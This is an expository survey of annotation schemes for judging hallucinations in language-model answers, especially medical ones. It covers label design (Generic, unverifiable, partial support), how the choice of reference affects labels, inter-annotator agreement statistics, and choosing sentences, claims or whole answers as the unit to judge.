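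| Equivalent | Same meaning in other words |
| Alternative-correct | A different answer that is also correct |
| Overinclusive-valid | Correct, with extra information that is also correct |
| Partial | Only part of the required information |
| Overinclusive-invalid | Correct, with extra information that is false |
| Invalid | Wrong in some other way |
| Contradictory | Contradicts the reference answer or a premise of the question |

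The first three classes rank about equally, and invalid ranks no lower than contradictory.

The answer with only the 16% figure fits this scheme's partial class. The scheme has no class for tangential or unrelated answers, so the cholesterol answer would have to be labelled invalid even though it is true. The vitamin C answer still fits neither overinclusive class, because its extra remark is true but irrelevant. The researchers describe the extra material in an overinclusive-valid answer as "accurate and relevant", and in an overinclusive-invalid answer as unsupported or false.

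The treatment of partial answers can change which model looks best. Human annotators applied the eight classes to about 1,000 answers from each of three older models. If only the first four classes count as correct, GPT-4o leads with 827, ahead of Qwen3-8B with 811 and Gemini 2.0 Flash with 532. If partial answers count too, as they would under BioGen's "at least partially" wording, Qwen3-8B leads with 884, ahead of GPT-4o with 864 and Gemini with 783. The gap between the top two is small in both cases, but about a quarter of Gemini's answers count as correct only when partial answers are included.

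### Whether the labels form a scale

The classes in CAP-Correctness have an order, and the 2023 answer labels seem to have one too, from unrelated through related to direct. The order matters when researchers measure agreement. If the labels are nominal, meaning that they are names without an order, every disagreement counts the same. If they are ordered, a disagreement between neighbours can count for less than one between opposite ends. Two common ways to do this are to count the steps between the labels or to square that number. With the largest possible disagreement set to 1, the weights are:

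| Labels from two annotators | Nominal | Ordered, by steps | Ordered, by squared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangential and Entailed | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Query-Inconsistent and Tangential | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Query-Inconsistent and Entailed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Yotkova and colleagues show how much the weighting can matter. A language model wrote most of their answers, asked for one class at a time, and people relabelled 1,638 examples. The two sets of labels were compared using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. For the same judgements, kappa was 0.779 when all disagreements counted equally, 0.825 when they were weighted by the number of steps between classes, and 0.879 when they were weighted by the square of that number. Kappa rose because people and the model disagreed mostly about classes that are close together in the list. Weighting alone doesn't guarantee a rise, since it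 also reduces the disagreement expected by chance. Only one person labelled each example, so the figures don't show how well people agree with one another.

Weighting disagreements between labels makes sense only if the order of the labels does. Yotkova and colleagues accept that other users may want to rank partial answers above wordy but correct ones. The order of the three 2023 labels is reasonable as a measure of how directly an answer addresses the question. It is less convincing as a measure of harm, because a reader will spot an unrelated answer at once but may mistake a tangential one for a real answer. The weighting also treats disagreements at the two boundaries equally, although only those between Query-Inconsistent and Tangential affect the hallucination rate as the team defined it.

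Ji and colleagues don't report whether they treated the labels as ordered when they calculated Krippendorff's alpha. Annotators labelled ChatGPT's answers only Tangential or Entailed, and with two labels alpha is the same whether or not they are treated as ordered. For Vicuna's answers, the choice can affect alpha only because there was a single judgement of Query-Inconsistent.

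## Sentences with nothing to check: the generic label

Ji and colleagues provided the label Generic for sentences such as "I hope this helps!", which contain nothing an annotator could check against a medical abstract. Without it, the nearest fit would be Fact-Inconsistent, which includes anything the sources can't verify, so polite remarks would make a model look less accurate.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had no such label in *FActScore*. They asked annotators to check biographies written by language models against Wikipedia, one piece of information at a time, and to mark each piece as supported, not supported or irrelevant. The team then examined 30 "not supported" pieces from PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web. Five were opinions, such as praise for the achievements of the actor Chadwick Boseman, and had been counted as errors. Opinions also made up 21% of the disagreements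 between annotators that the team examined. The team chose biographies partly because they contain few opinions, so the problem is probably worse in advice or conversation.

### No claim, or a claim that says very little

These invented sentences could all appear in an answer to the question about statins and atrial fibrillation:

| Kind of sentence | Example | Does it make a claim? |
|---|---|---|
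| Greeting | "Hello, and thank you for your question." | No |
| Question to the user | "Would you like to know about side effects?" | No |
| Advice to see a doctor | "Please talk to your doctor before you take statins." | No, it recommends an action |
| Opinion | "Atrial fibrillation is a frightening thing to live with." | None that evidence could settle |
| Statement about the model | "As a language model, I can't read the newest studies." | Yes, but no medical source can settle it |
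| Definition | "Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat." | Yes |
| Vague truth | "Several treatments exist." | Yes, but it tells the reader almost nothing |

A sentence is Generic in the 2023 scheme if it "has no statement to judge". That covers greetings, questions, advice and opinions, but not definitions or vague truths, which a source could support. In everyday English, though, "generic" means unspecific, which describes "Several treatments exist" much better than "Hello". Ji and colleagues sum up their Generic figures by saying that ChatGPT tends to write "more general sentences" than Vicuna. Annotators may well have read the label the same way and used it for vague truths, but the published percentages can't show how often they did.

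An earlier generic label had the same ambiguity. In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) had people sort about 12,000 replies from dialogue systems by whether a given text supported them. The researchers added a generic category so that "Sorry, I'm not sure about this topic" would not count the same as a misleading claim. About 6% of the replies were labelled generic. The label doesn't distinguish greetings such as "Hello there!" from replies that are on the topic of the text but too vague to add anything. Krippendorff's alpha for the three categories was 0.7, so annotators could apply the mixed label fairly consistently.

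Definitions need checking because they can be wrong. The answer that called uveal melanoma a muscle tumour contained a false definition. TREC BioGen doesn't count definitions as assertions, so its annotators could pass over that error. Advice can also contain a claim, as in "Talk to your doctor, because statins can damage muscles."

ChatGPT's answer to the question about blocked neck arteries mixes several of these kinds. It opens with "As an AI language model" and says in the same sentence that the model found no evidence that shape can distinguish a clot from a fatty deposit. It then claims that MRI and ultrasound may give doctors more information, and advises consulting a specialist. The advice is Generic and the remark about MRI is a claim, but the opening sentence could be labeled as either. An annotator could read it as a report of the model's own search, which no medical source could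 confirm, or as a statement about the research, which conflicts with the five promising measures of shape listed in the reference answer. The main point of the answer counts as an error only under the second reading.

### A stricter test

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give annotators more guidance. Their guidelines define a verifiable factual claim as a statement that someone could objectively confirm or refute with evidence, and that is specific enough for a fact-checker to know what evidence to look for. Annotators ignore whether the statement is true, whether evidence for it exists, whether it has a citation and whether it is relevant to the question.

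A sentence can make a statement and still be labelled generic, because the test requires a specific claim. The guidelines treat "Climate change has had several significant economic effects, such as:" as an introduction to the claims in the list that follows. "Several treatments exist" would also be generic if it introduced a list. On its own, it is harder to label, because a fact-checker could quickly confirm it.

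A sentence needs only one checkable part to avoid the generic label. "John, the CEO of Company X, is a notable example of strong leadership" is mostly an opinion, but anyone can check whether John is the CEO. An annotator who judged only the main point would miss an error in that part. The label also depends on context. The list item "Investing in renewable energy sources" is advice in a list of steps that businesses should take, but a claim in a list of things that a particular company has done.

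The guidelines also exclude speculation, such as "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare." That rule is risky for medical answers, where writers routinely hedge their findings. For instance, Vicuna's wrong answer about the breath of newborn babies used "may". If annotators treated every "may" as speculation, they would label this error Generic, and it would not count toward the error rate. A medical scheme could avoid this by separating guesses about the future from cautious statements about existing evidence.

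### How well people agreed on what is a claim

Metropolitansky and Larson needed human labels to test Claimify, their program for extracting claims. They used 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, containing 6,490 sentences. The annotators were one of the two authors and two colleagues from their research group, all familiar with language technology. For each sentence, they recorded whether it contained a verifiable claim and whether they were confident about the label.

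All three annotators first labelled the same nine answers independently and discussed their disagreements, then did the same with nine more. They divided the remaining 378 answers so that two annotators labelled each one. Alpha was 0.44 in the first practice round, 0.54 in the second and 0.72 in the final round. In the final round, both annotators were confident about 82% of the sentences, and alpha for those sentences was 0.86.

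These figures allow a rough estimate of how often annotators disagreed on the doubtful sentences. About 63% of sentences contained a claim according to the final labels, so two people labeling at random in that proportion would disagree 47% of the time (2 × 0.63 × 0.37). An alpha of 0.72 means that actual disagreement was 28% of that, or about 13% of sentences. If the proportion was similar among the confident labels, the annotators disagreed on about 7% of those sentences and on more than 40% of the doubtful ones, so they did little better than chance on nearly a fifth of all sentences.

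*Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025) argues that low agreement is a sign of incomplete or ambiguous guidelines. Agreement could have risen from 0.44 to 0.72 because discussion cleared up the ambiguities, or because the three colleagues learned one another's habits. In the second case, strangers with the same written guidelines would agree less.

The author who took part in the labelling also settled disagreements in the final round. Claimify's labels matched the final ones for 91.8% of the sentences tested, the best result of the six programs compared. But someone who had helped to design Claimify decided the "correct" label for the contested sentences, which may have raised its score slightly.

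### Irrelevant and uncheckable claims in automatic scores

Min and colleagues' "irrelevant" label is easy to confuse with Generic, but it applies to sentences that do make claims. Annotators used it when a model wrote about the wrong person, and when a statement depended on an earlier one that Wikipedia didn't support. For example, one biography said that the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*. The annotators found no support for this, so they marked the statement that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show as irrelevant, although it is easy to check.

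According to the instructions, irrelevant statements should come out of the biography without any check. Yet the published scores match a calculation that divides the supported statements by all statements, including irrelevant ones. Leaving those out changes the scores considerably:

| System | Published score | Score without irrelevant statements |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 64.5% |
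| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 85.4% |

PerplexityAI gains the most because it often copied search results that had nothing to do with the person. This is a fault of relevance, but the published score counts it as a lack of factual support. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a version built with open-source models, uses the same formula.

SAFE, a fact-checking program from 2024, reuses most of the original instructions for extracting statements. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE extracted nearly everything, including "I am 1000% better", "3.2 is a number" and "All My Sons has key themes". Such statements can lower or raise a score. No source will support the first, so it counts against the model, while the statement about 3.2 is trivially true and counts in the model's favor. *MedScore* (2025), a method for medical answers, adds that repeated claims can also distort a score, because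 the same fact counts several times.

Song and colleagues built a program, VeriScore, that extracts only verifiable claims and ignores advice, fiction and opinions. Three annotators compared its lists of claims with SAFE's and chose the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. They preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. VeriScore found between 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence in short stories and 2.31 in continuations of non-fiction books, with 2.08 in biographies. A scheme that works for biographies without a generic label could therefore fail badly on other kinds of text.

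VeriScore may leave out too much. When Metropolitansky and Larson ran it on the Copilot answers, it found a claim in 40% of the sentences, compared with 99% for SAFE and about 63% for people. VeriScore missed about a third of the sentences in which people saw a claim. SAFE extracted something from more than 93% of the sentences in which people saw no claim, perhaps because its instructions don't cover such sentences.

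Later work has mostly kept the narrower approach. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version of VeriScore, excludes personal experiences, opinions, hypotheticals, suggestions, advice and instructions. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with a newer model to extract the claims. MedScore uses its own definition of a verifiable claim because its developers thought VeriScore's definition, which describes a single event or state, was a poor fit for medical answers.

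### The effect on the error rate

Vicuna's direct answers had an error rate of 8.69% across all sentences, including the 13.24% labeled Generic, which can't be wrong. Excluding the Generic sentences, the rate is 8.69 / (100 − 13.24), or 10.0%.

Suppose a second system makes exactly the same claims as Vicuna, right and wrong, but surrounds them with greetings and advice to see a doctor. For every 1,000 sentences that Vicuna writes, it adds 500 Generic ones:

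| | Vicuna | Invented system |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-Inconsistent | 87 | 87 |
| Fact-Consistent | 781 | 781 |
| Generic | 132 | 632 |
| All sentences | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Errors among all sentences | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Errors among sentences with a claim | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The invented system is no more accurate, and its answers take longer to read. But its error rate among all sentences is almost three points lower, a bigger drop than the rewriting method produced for either model.

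This effect accounted for little of Vicuna's published improvement. If rewriting had left its claims just as error-prone, the extra Generic sentences alone would have lowered the error rate from 8.69% to 8.45%, or about 0.24 points of the 1.31-point drop.

Leaving Generic sentences out of the error rate can reverse a ranking. Among all sentences, ChatGPT's direct answers had a lower error rate than Vicuna's, 8.06% against 8.69%. But about a quarter of ChatGPT's sentences were Generic, and among sentences with a claim its error rate was higher, 10.9% against 10.0%. This reversal holds unless the percentage point missing from ChatGPT's figures belongs to Fact-Inconsistent, in which case ChatGPT did worse on both measures. With 50 answers per model, the gap is too small to show which model was more accurate.

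Counting only sentences with a claim lets a model score perfectly by making one safe claim and filling the rest of the answer with pleasantries. VeriScore addresses this by taking the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target, up to a maximum of 1. The target is the median number of claims in all models' answers to that kind of question. If the target is ten, an answer with two claims, both supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, and scores 0.33. An answer with ten claims, nine of them supported, scores 0.9.

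Neither correction works if vague truths count as ordinary claims. If the 500 extra sentences in the example were all like "Several treatments exist" and annotators labelled them Fact-Consistent, the error rate among sentences with a claim would drop from 10.0% to 6.4%. VeriScore's recall would also rise, up to its maximum. Labelling these sentences Generic would keep the error rate at 10.0%, but would hide whether a model's answers contain vague claims or polite phrases. Designers can avoid both problems by giving vague truths their own label or by adding a separate judgement of usefulness. BioGen takes the second approach, counting "several treatment options" as an assertion but marking trivial assertions as unnecessary.

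## Supported, contradicted or unverifiable: checking a sentence against a reference

To check a sentence against a reference, an annotator finds the relevant passage, compares the two and chooses a label. The sentence is supported if the passage backs it, contradicted if the passage is incompatible with it, and unverifiable if the permitted sources neither support nor contradict it.

*ANAH* (Ji, Gu and colleagues, 2024) applies these steps in a dataset of about 12,000 sentences from English and Chinese answers. For each sentence, the annotator copies out the relevant fragment of the reference and chooses one of four types: no hallucination, contradictory, unverifiable or no fact. This scheme separates contradictory sentences from unverifiable ones, which the label Fact-Inconsistent had combined in Ji's 2023 medical study. If the sentence has an error, the annotator also writes a correction.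 Annotating by hand took about 20 minutes per answer, so GPT-4 made a first attempt and people checked and revised it.

In the published example, the question is what Omar Khayyam contributed to mathematics, and the reference is an encyclopedia article about him. The first sentence of the answer agrees with the article. The other three received these labels:

| Claim in the answer | Type | Correction |
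|---|---|---|
| He wrote "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle" | Contradictory | Change the title to "On the division of a quadrant of a circle" |
| He contributed to the development of the decimal system | Unverifiable | Delete the claim |
| "I hope my reply is helpful." | No fact | None |

Annotators can test a label by writing a correction. If the reference contains something to replace the error with, it probably contradicts the sentence. If the annotator can only delete the claim, the reference probably doesn't address it.

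Even so, the label for the treatise is doubtful. According to the article, Khayyam's surviving mathematical works "include" three titles, so there may be others, surviving or lost. The article neither mentions the treatise nor rules it out, so a strict annotator would call the claim unverifiable. The label makes sense only if the model garbled one of the three titles, and an annotator who has to write a correction may be more inclined to assume that it did.

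Finding the right passage is often the hardest step. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested programs that search for evidence and then judge a claim. When they replaced the passages the programs had found with ones chosen by human annotators, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points.

Comparing the passage with the sentence can also require calculation and judgment. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the claim is that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, but the passage gives the dose as 5–10 mg per kilogram of body weight. The two agree for anyone who weighs between 40 and 80 kg. For a heavier adult, 400 mg is below the stated range, and an annotator has to decide whether that makes the general claim wrong.

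### One sentence and three references

Take an invented sentence about a trial: "Patients took the statin for seven days before the operation." Its label depends on what the annotator may read:

| Reference | What it contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The abstract | Patients took a statin before the operation | Unverifiable |
| The full article | Patients took a statin for 14 days before the operation | Contradicted |
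| The open web | The article, and a later notice from the journal that 14 was a misprint for seven | Supported |

The sentence is true throughout. The annotator with the full article made no mistake but still labelled the sentence contradicted. On the open web, an annotator who found the article but missed the notice would do the same, perhaps with more confidence after reading a news story that repeated the misprint.

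Huang and colleagues report a medical answer that claimed dizziness upon standing is also known as orthostatic hypotension. A clinician had marked this as an error, because orthostatic hypotension is a specific diagnosis. GPT-5.4 checked the claim against passages from medical articles and textbooks, which define the condition as a drop in blood pressure that may or may not cause dizziness, and chose Refuted. It then checked the same claim against Google results and chose Supported. Several of those results gave the correct definition, but one, from a university health system, contained the careless phrase "Feeling dizzy when standing up (orthostatic hypotension)".

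A larger reference does not always produce better labels. In the same study, GPT-5.4 checked 86 sentences in which clinicians had confirmed errors. It refuted a claim in 22 of them when it used the medical collection and in 15 when it used Google. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no reason to expect that searching the web instead of a medical collection will improve a check.

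### What "unverifiable" describes

The label "unverifiable" means that a particular search of particular sources did not settle whether the sentence is true. The label depends on that search and those sources, since no sentence is unverifiable in itself.

Some schemes specify how far annotators should search. *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced HELM, a dataset unrelated to Stanford's benchmark of the same name. Its annotators checked passages from six language models against Wikipedia first, and used Google when Wikipedia had nothing relevant. They marked a sentence unverifiable if they found nothing in Wikipedia or the top 20 search results to "confirm the accuracy" of it. Taken literally, this would include sentences that the sources contradict, but the researchers presumably meant sentences that the sources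 neither confirm nor contradict. The annotators were not allowed to use ChatGPT or similar models.

Checking only the first 20 results keeps the work manageable, but it makes the label depend on the search terms, the date and Google's ranking. A sentence supported only by result 21 would be labeled unverifiable. The published counts for HELM separate only hallucination from non-hallucination, so they don't show how often this happened.

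ANAH widens the search in stages. GPT-4 first gets a window of about 400 tokens (words or parts of words) from the reference for an English sentence, or 540 for a Chinese one. If it labels the sentence unverifiable because the search missed the right passage, it gets a window six times as long, and people handle the remaining cases. An unverifiable label from the last stage is stronger evidence that the reference lacks the relevant information than one from the first.

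Huang and colleagues measured how much the search affects the labels. They kept the claims, the medical collection and the judge (GPT-5.4) the same and changed only the program that looked for relevant passages. The judge chose No Evidence for 26.0% of claims with MedCPT, a widely used medical search program, and for 8.0% with Qwen3, a newer general-purpose one. More than two thirds of the claims that had seemed unverifiable did so because of the weaker search. Most of them moved to Supported, whose share rose from 65.0% to 78.3%, while Refuted rose from 5.0% to 7.1%. The judge was a model, so some of its new labels may be wrong, but its No Evidence labels clearly depended as much on the search as on the claims.

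In the Japanese dataset described by Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, three annotators checked each claim against the same preselected set of up to ten web pages, all from an approved list of sites. They chose NotEnoughInfo for 29.2% of claims, although only two of the 1,913 claims had no pages. The researchers left out PDF files because long documents would take too long to read. Official reports are often PDFs, so some of the NotEnoughInfo claims might be easy to settle if PDFs were allowed.

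If one of the three annotators finds a passage that supports or refutes the claim and the other two choose NotEnoughInfo, that annotator's label stands. A majority vote would make little sense, because the other two may have missed the passage. But this rule also lets one annotator who misreads a passage overrule two who read it correctly. To test for this, Niwa and colleagues gave the chosen passages for 50 claims to two new annotators. Both agreed with the original label for 94% of the claims.

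### What merging hides

The 2023 medical scheme counted contradicted and unverifiable sentences together. Suppose two systems each write 1,000 sentences that contain a claim:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 900 | 900 |
| Contradicted | 90 | 10 |
| Unverifiable | 10 | 90 |
| Merged error rate | 10% | 10% |
| False sentences, if the reference is correct | 90 to 100 | 10 to 100 |

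The merged rate is the same, but System A has made at least 90 false statements and System B may have made only ten. The actual difference depends on how many of the unverifiable sentences are false. If half are, A has 95 false sentences and B has 55. If 90% are, the totals are 99 and 91, and merging the labels hides very little difference. Over 90% of the unsupported additions in the news summaries that Maynez and colleagues examined were false, so a merged label would have been a fair approximation for that material. It is a poor approximation when the reference is a short abstract and the answers contain a lot of ordinary medical knowledge that an abstract would not normally include.

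In ANAH, unverifiable sentences outnumbered contradictory ones in both languages, whether or not the model had seen the reference when it wrote the answer. They made up between 56% and 67% of the two groups combined.

The two labels also call for different responses. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to check statements from summaries of hospital stays against the patient's other records. A statement is Not Supported if the records contradict it or support only part of it, and Not Addressed if they don't mention it. A clinician reviewing a summary would want to correct a contradiction, but a statement that the records don't mention could be either an invention or something new that the doctor has just learned from the patient and wants to add.

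There is a reasonable case for merging when the aim is to find errors rather than to count them. The sentences that clinicians had confirmed as wrong in the study by Huang and colleagues were part of a set of 225. The published percentages correspond to these counts for GPT-5.4:

| Labels that raise an alarm | Sentences flagged | Confirmed errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 39 | 22 of 86 | 17 |
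| Refuted, No Evidence or Ambiguous | 102 | 48 of 86 | 54 |

The wider rule catches more than twice as many errors. Someone with time to check 102 sentences might well prefer it, but it would be wrong to report all 102 as false. These counts also make both rules look better than they would on the full collection of about 10,000 sentences, where errors are much rarer. A clinician had originally marked all 225 sentences counted here as errors, and a second review cleared 139 of them. In the full collection, the published figures imply that only about 3% of the sentences flagged by the wider rule were among those that clinicians had marked.

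### Partial support and patient records

Chung and colleagues' dataset contains 13,290 statements about 100 patients, and three clinicians labelled each statement. It shows how much the boundary between the two negative labels depends on the records.

A language model wrote half of the summaries using only the records in the dataset, which are mostly notes from intensive care. The patients' own doctors wrote the other half, and they had also seen notes from other wards and talked to the patients. Many of the doctors' statements were therefore missing from the records for reasons unrelated to accuracy. An annotator who counted every unsupported statement as an error would conclude that the doctors had made up parts of their patients' histories.

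Clinicians found the negative labels hard to apply. On statements that at least one of the three called Supported, agreement ranged from 66% to 89%, depending on who wrote the summary and how the researchers divided it into statements. Agreement was only 31% to 34% on statements that at least one called Not Supported, and 31% to 51% for Not Addressed. A two-to-one vote gives 33% agreement, because only one of the three pairs of clinicians matches, so the three seem almost never to have chosen Not Supported unanimously.

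VeriFact uses a language model to label statements as the clinicians did. It found most of the supported statements but too often chose Not Supported where clinicians had chosen Not Addressed. When the researchers merged these two negative labels, its agreement with the clinicians on the doctors' summaries rose by 10 to 15 percentage points. This increase came from removing a distinction that both the program and the clinicians had found difficult, so it does not show that the program got better at reading records.

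Partial support causes some of this difficulty. Suppose a patient's records mention a fever but not how high it was, and the summary gives a temperature of 39 degrees. Under the definitions, one clinician could choose Not Supported because the statement is only partly supported, and another could choose Not Addressed because the records don't include a temperature.

Other schemes label partial support differently. Under the instructions in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), human annotators checking automatic labels choose "Cannot tell from evidence" when the evidence covers only part of the claim or is off the subject, vague, cut off or conflicting. Anyone who compares error rates across datasets needs to know which of these rules applied.

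### Five labels and the people who tried to match them

One solution is to add a separate label for partial support. In *MEDFACT*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used five labels for 7,409 medical claims from a language model's answers in Chinese. For each claim, they had a model condense the top three Google results into a single piece of evidence. They used another model call to suggest a label, which two undergraduates with medical backgrounds reviewed and corrected.

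The researchers also measured how well people could reproduce the labels on a sample of 2,000 claims:

| Label | Meaning | Share of dataset | Human F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence fully supports the claim | 66.43% | 95.82 |
| Refuted | Any of the evidence contradicts the claim | 0.97% | 84.21 |
| Partially Supported | The evidence gives partial support, with uncertainties | 20.73% | 78.75 |
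| Uncertain | The evidence is related but doesn't support or refute the claim, even in part | 10.06% | 69.65 |
| Not Applicable | The evidence is completely irrelevant | 1.81% | 56.67 |

The F1 score for a label is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of people's uses of the label that match the dataset, and recall, the share of the dataset's uses that people reproduced. The original table abbreviates Not Applicable to "NOT", which is easy to misread as "not supported".

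The two lowest scores belong to the two labels that a simpler scheme would call unverifiable. In the published example of Uncertain, the claim gives a normal range for a liver enzyme, and the evidence describes the enzyme without giving a range. In the example of Not Applicable, the claim is that less stress and more sleep may help sexual function, and the evidence is about preventing an irregular heartbeat. Not Applicable describes a failed search, since better search results could move the claim to any of the other four labels. The line between the two labels is also vague, because the heartbeat evidence also discusses stress and sleep and so is not completely irrelevant to the claim.

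These scores are a limited measure of human ability because Chen and colleagues don't specify who labelled the sample, and because the scores measure agreement with the dataset's labels, which can be wrong. The scores for the rare labels are also based on few cases. If the sample had the same proportions of labels as the dataset, it contained about 19 refuted claims and 36 that were Not Applicable.

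The dataset's labels can be inconsistent. One published answer claims that liver disease may turn urine dark and that it may make stools pale. The condensed evidence for both claims is the same sentence, which names dark or orange urine as a possible sign of liver trouble, particularly when pale stools and jaundice accompany it. The final label is Supported for the claim about stools but Uncertain for the claim about urine, which the human reviewer changed from the model's suggestion of Partially Supported. The reviewer's label is hard to defend because the evidence bears on urine at least as directly as on stools.

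### Incomplete, outdated and conflicting references

The main effect of an incomplete reference is that more sentences are labeled unverifiable. Chung and colleagues warn that a patient who is new to a hospital will have few records there, so their program would label much of an accurate summary Not Addressed. The remedy is to add sources or to report how much the reference covers, because even a careful annotator can't check a sentence against missing records.

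Outdated references are more dangerous because they can produce a definite label that is wrong. If a doctor corrects a mistaken diagnosis in a new note, the old note usually stays in the file. VeriFact can find the old note, treat it as true and label a false statement Supported.

Niwa and colleagues attach a reference date to every label, normally the day they collected the evidence, and count a claim as supported if it was true on that date. They judged that 46% of their questions, such as whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app, have answers that could change over time. Without a date, nobody could tell whether a later disagreement with a label came from an error or from a change in the facts. The medical passages that Huang and colleagues used carry no publication dates, so the researchers could not measure how often old evidence had caused the models to make mistakes.

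The schemes also differ in how they label claims when sources conflict. Huang and colleagues label such claims Ambiguous, and GPT-5.4 gave that label to between 3.7% and 6.6% of claims, depending on the search program. MedFact defines a claim as Refuted if even one source contradicts it, including when the other two support it. A separate label describes the evidence more accurately, but the reader still doesn't know which source to trust.

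Designers can avoid some conflicts by ranking the sources in advance. HELM in effect does this, because annotators turn to Google only when Wikipedia lacks relevant information. In medicine, official guidelines and systematic reviews normally rank above single trials, and trials above case reports and opinions. Ranking whole websites is cruder, because careful and careless pages on the same site get the same rank. The approved list used by Niwa and colleagues includes government, university, company and news sites. The misleading phrase about dizziness came from the kind of institution that would be on such a list.

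### When silence counts as contradiction

Annotators and models sometimes treat a source that doesn't mention a claim as evidence against the claim. For example, the published output of the program VeriFact labels a patient's history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, Not Supported, with the explanation that the records did not mention it "despite a history of extensive cardiac issues". By VeriFact's own definitions, a condition that the records don't mention should be labeled Not Addressed.

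Huang and colleagues looked for this kind of mistake in the written reasoning of six models. They had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sort the faults in 281 pieces of reasoning from each one. One category was inferential overreach, described in their results table as treating evidence that does not contradict a claim as refuting it. It appeared in 6.4% of the pieces from GPT-5.4, the best of the six, and 22.1% of those from Gemma 3, the worst.

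These percentages probably overstate how often the models treated a claim as refuted when the evidence didn't address it. Elsewhere, the paper defines the category as any conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, and its examples are of models that read too much support into a passage. Human coders also agreed only moderately with Claude on the group of faults that includes this one (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45). The study still shows that models often draw conclusions their evidence doesn't justify, and that the rate varies widely between models.

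*LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, tries to prevent the mistake by explicitly instructing the judge to choose "refuted" only if the evidence contains a positive statement incompatible with the claim. For example, a claim that something was founded in 1850 is refuted if the evidence gives 1920, but the label is "insufficient" if the evidence gives no year. The instruction comes with three worked examples because, the paper argues, a judge would otherwise count gaps in the evidence as false claims and inflate the error rate.

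Such a rule is harder to apply to claims that something did not happen. One example from Niwa and colleagues is the claim that Japan's weather agency has made no announcement of extreme heat starting in April 2024. News sites rarely report that an agency has announced nothing, so most such claims would be unverifiable under a strict rule. Under the guidelines, annotators instead choose Supported if none of the candidate pages mentions the announcement, and note that they found no mention of it.

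The exception is practical but inconsistent. If the pages don't mention an announcement by the agency, the claim that it has made none is labelled Supported, while the claim that it has made one is labelled NotEnoughInfo, even though the first can be true only if the second is false. The lack of a mention is good evidence if the reference is the agency's complete list of announcements, but weak evidence if it is ten pages from a web search. A scheme could let annotators treat the lack of a mention as evidence only when the source would be expected to mention the event, and apply the same rule to both claims.

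## Whole answers, sentences, claims or spans: choosing the unit to judge

An annotator can judge an answer as a whole or by sentence, claim or span. A claim is a single piece of information from the answer, usually reworded to make sense alone. A span is any stretch of text that the annotator highlights, from part of a word to several sentences. Judging smaller units shows more exactly where an error is, but it takes longer, and the units can lose the context that gives them their meaning.

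The invented examples below show what a sentence label can miss. The reference for the first two is the library's notice, and the reference for the third is a leaflet that allows either 200 mg of a drug twice a day or 400 mg once a day.

| Text | Problem |
|---|---|
| "The library dates from 1908 and opens on Sundays." | One claim is true and the other is false |
| "The museum is next door. It opens at nine." | The second sentence depends on the first for its meaning |
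| "Take 200 mg in the morning and 200 mg in the evening. Take 400 mg at noon." | Each sentence agrees with the leaflet, but together they double the dose |

The first sentence needs a label for each claim, because a single label would hide that the date is correct. *ElementCheck* (2026), a method for fact-checking long answers, breaks up complex sentences for this reason.

On its own, "It opens at nine" seems to be about the library and agrees with the notice. After the first sentence, it is about the museum, which the notice doesn't mention, so it is unverifiable. *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a real case. A model is asked for David Sandberg's first film as a director and wrongly names *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*. It adds, "This film won the Palme d'Or at the Cannes Film Festival". That is true of the film it named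 but not of Sandberg's first film, *Lights Out*, so annotators could reasonably disagree about the label.

Designers can reword such sentences or show annotators the surrounding text. Niwa and colleagues let annotators read the whole answer while they judged each claim. Conversations need even more context. In *VISTA* (2025), a study of fact-checking in dialogue, some replies that earlier annotators had called unverifiable could be checked once someone read the previous turns.

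Splitting the text further doesn't help with the double dose. To catch it, someone has to read the two sentences together.

### CQA-Eval: the same answers judged both ways

In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared ratings of whole answers with ratings of sentences. They took 100 questions that patients had written on a health app, each with an answer from doctors, and had GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B answer them too. They left four of the 300 answers out of the analysis because the length limit had cut them off. Two groups of three physicians each judged the answers to 50 of the questions.

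The physicians rated each answer once as a whole and once by sentence, with other answers in between. For the sentence ratings, they judged up to six randomly chosen sentences, each highlighted in turn within the full answer. They rated whether the text was correct, whether it was relevant and whether it communicated risks. The team reduced the five-point ratings to agree, neutral or disagree.

The team also combined each physician's sentence ratings into a verdict on the answer. One incorrect sentence made the answer incorrect, while one relevant sentence was enough to make it relevant. The table gives agreement as Randolph's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what people would reach by using all the labels equally often at random:

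| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence | Sentences combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
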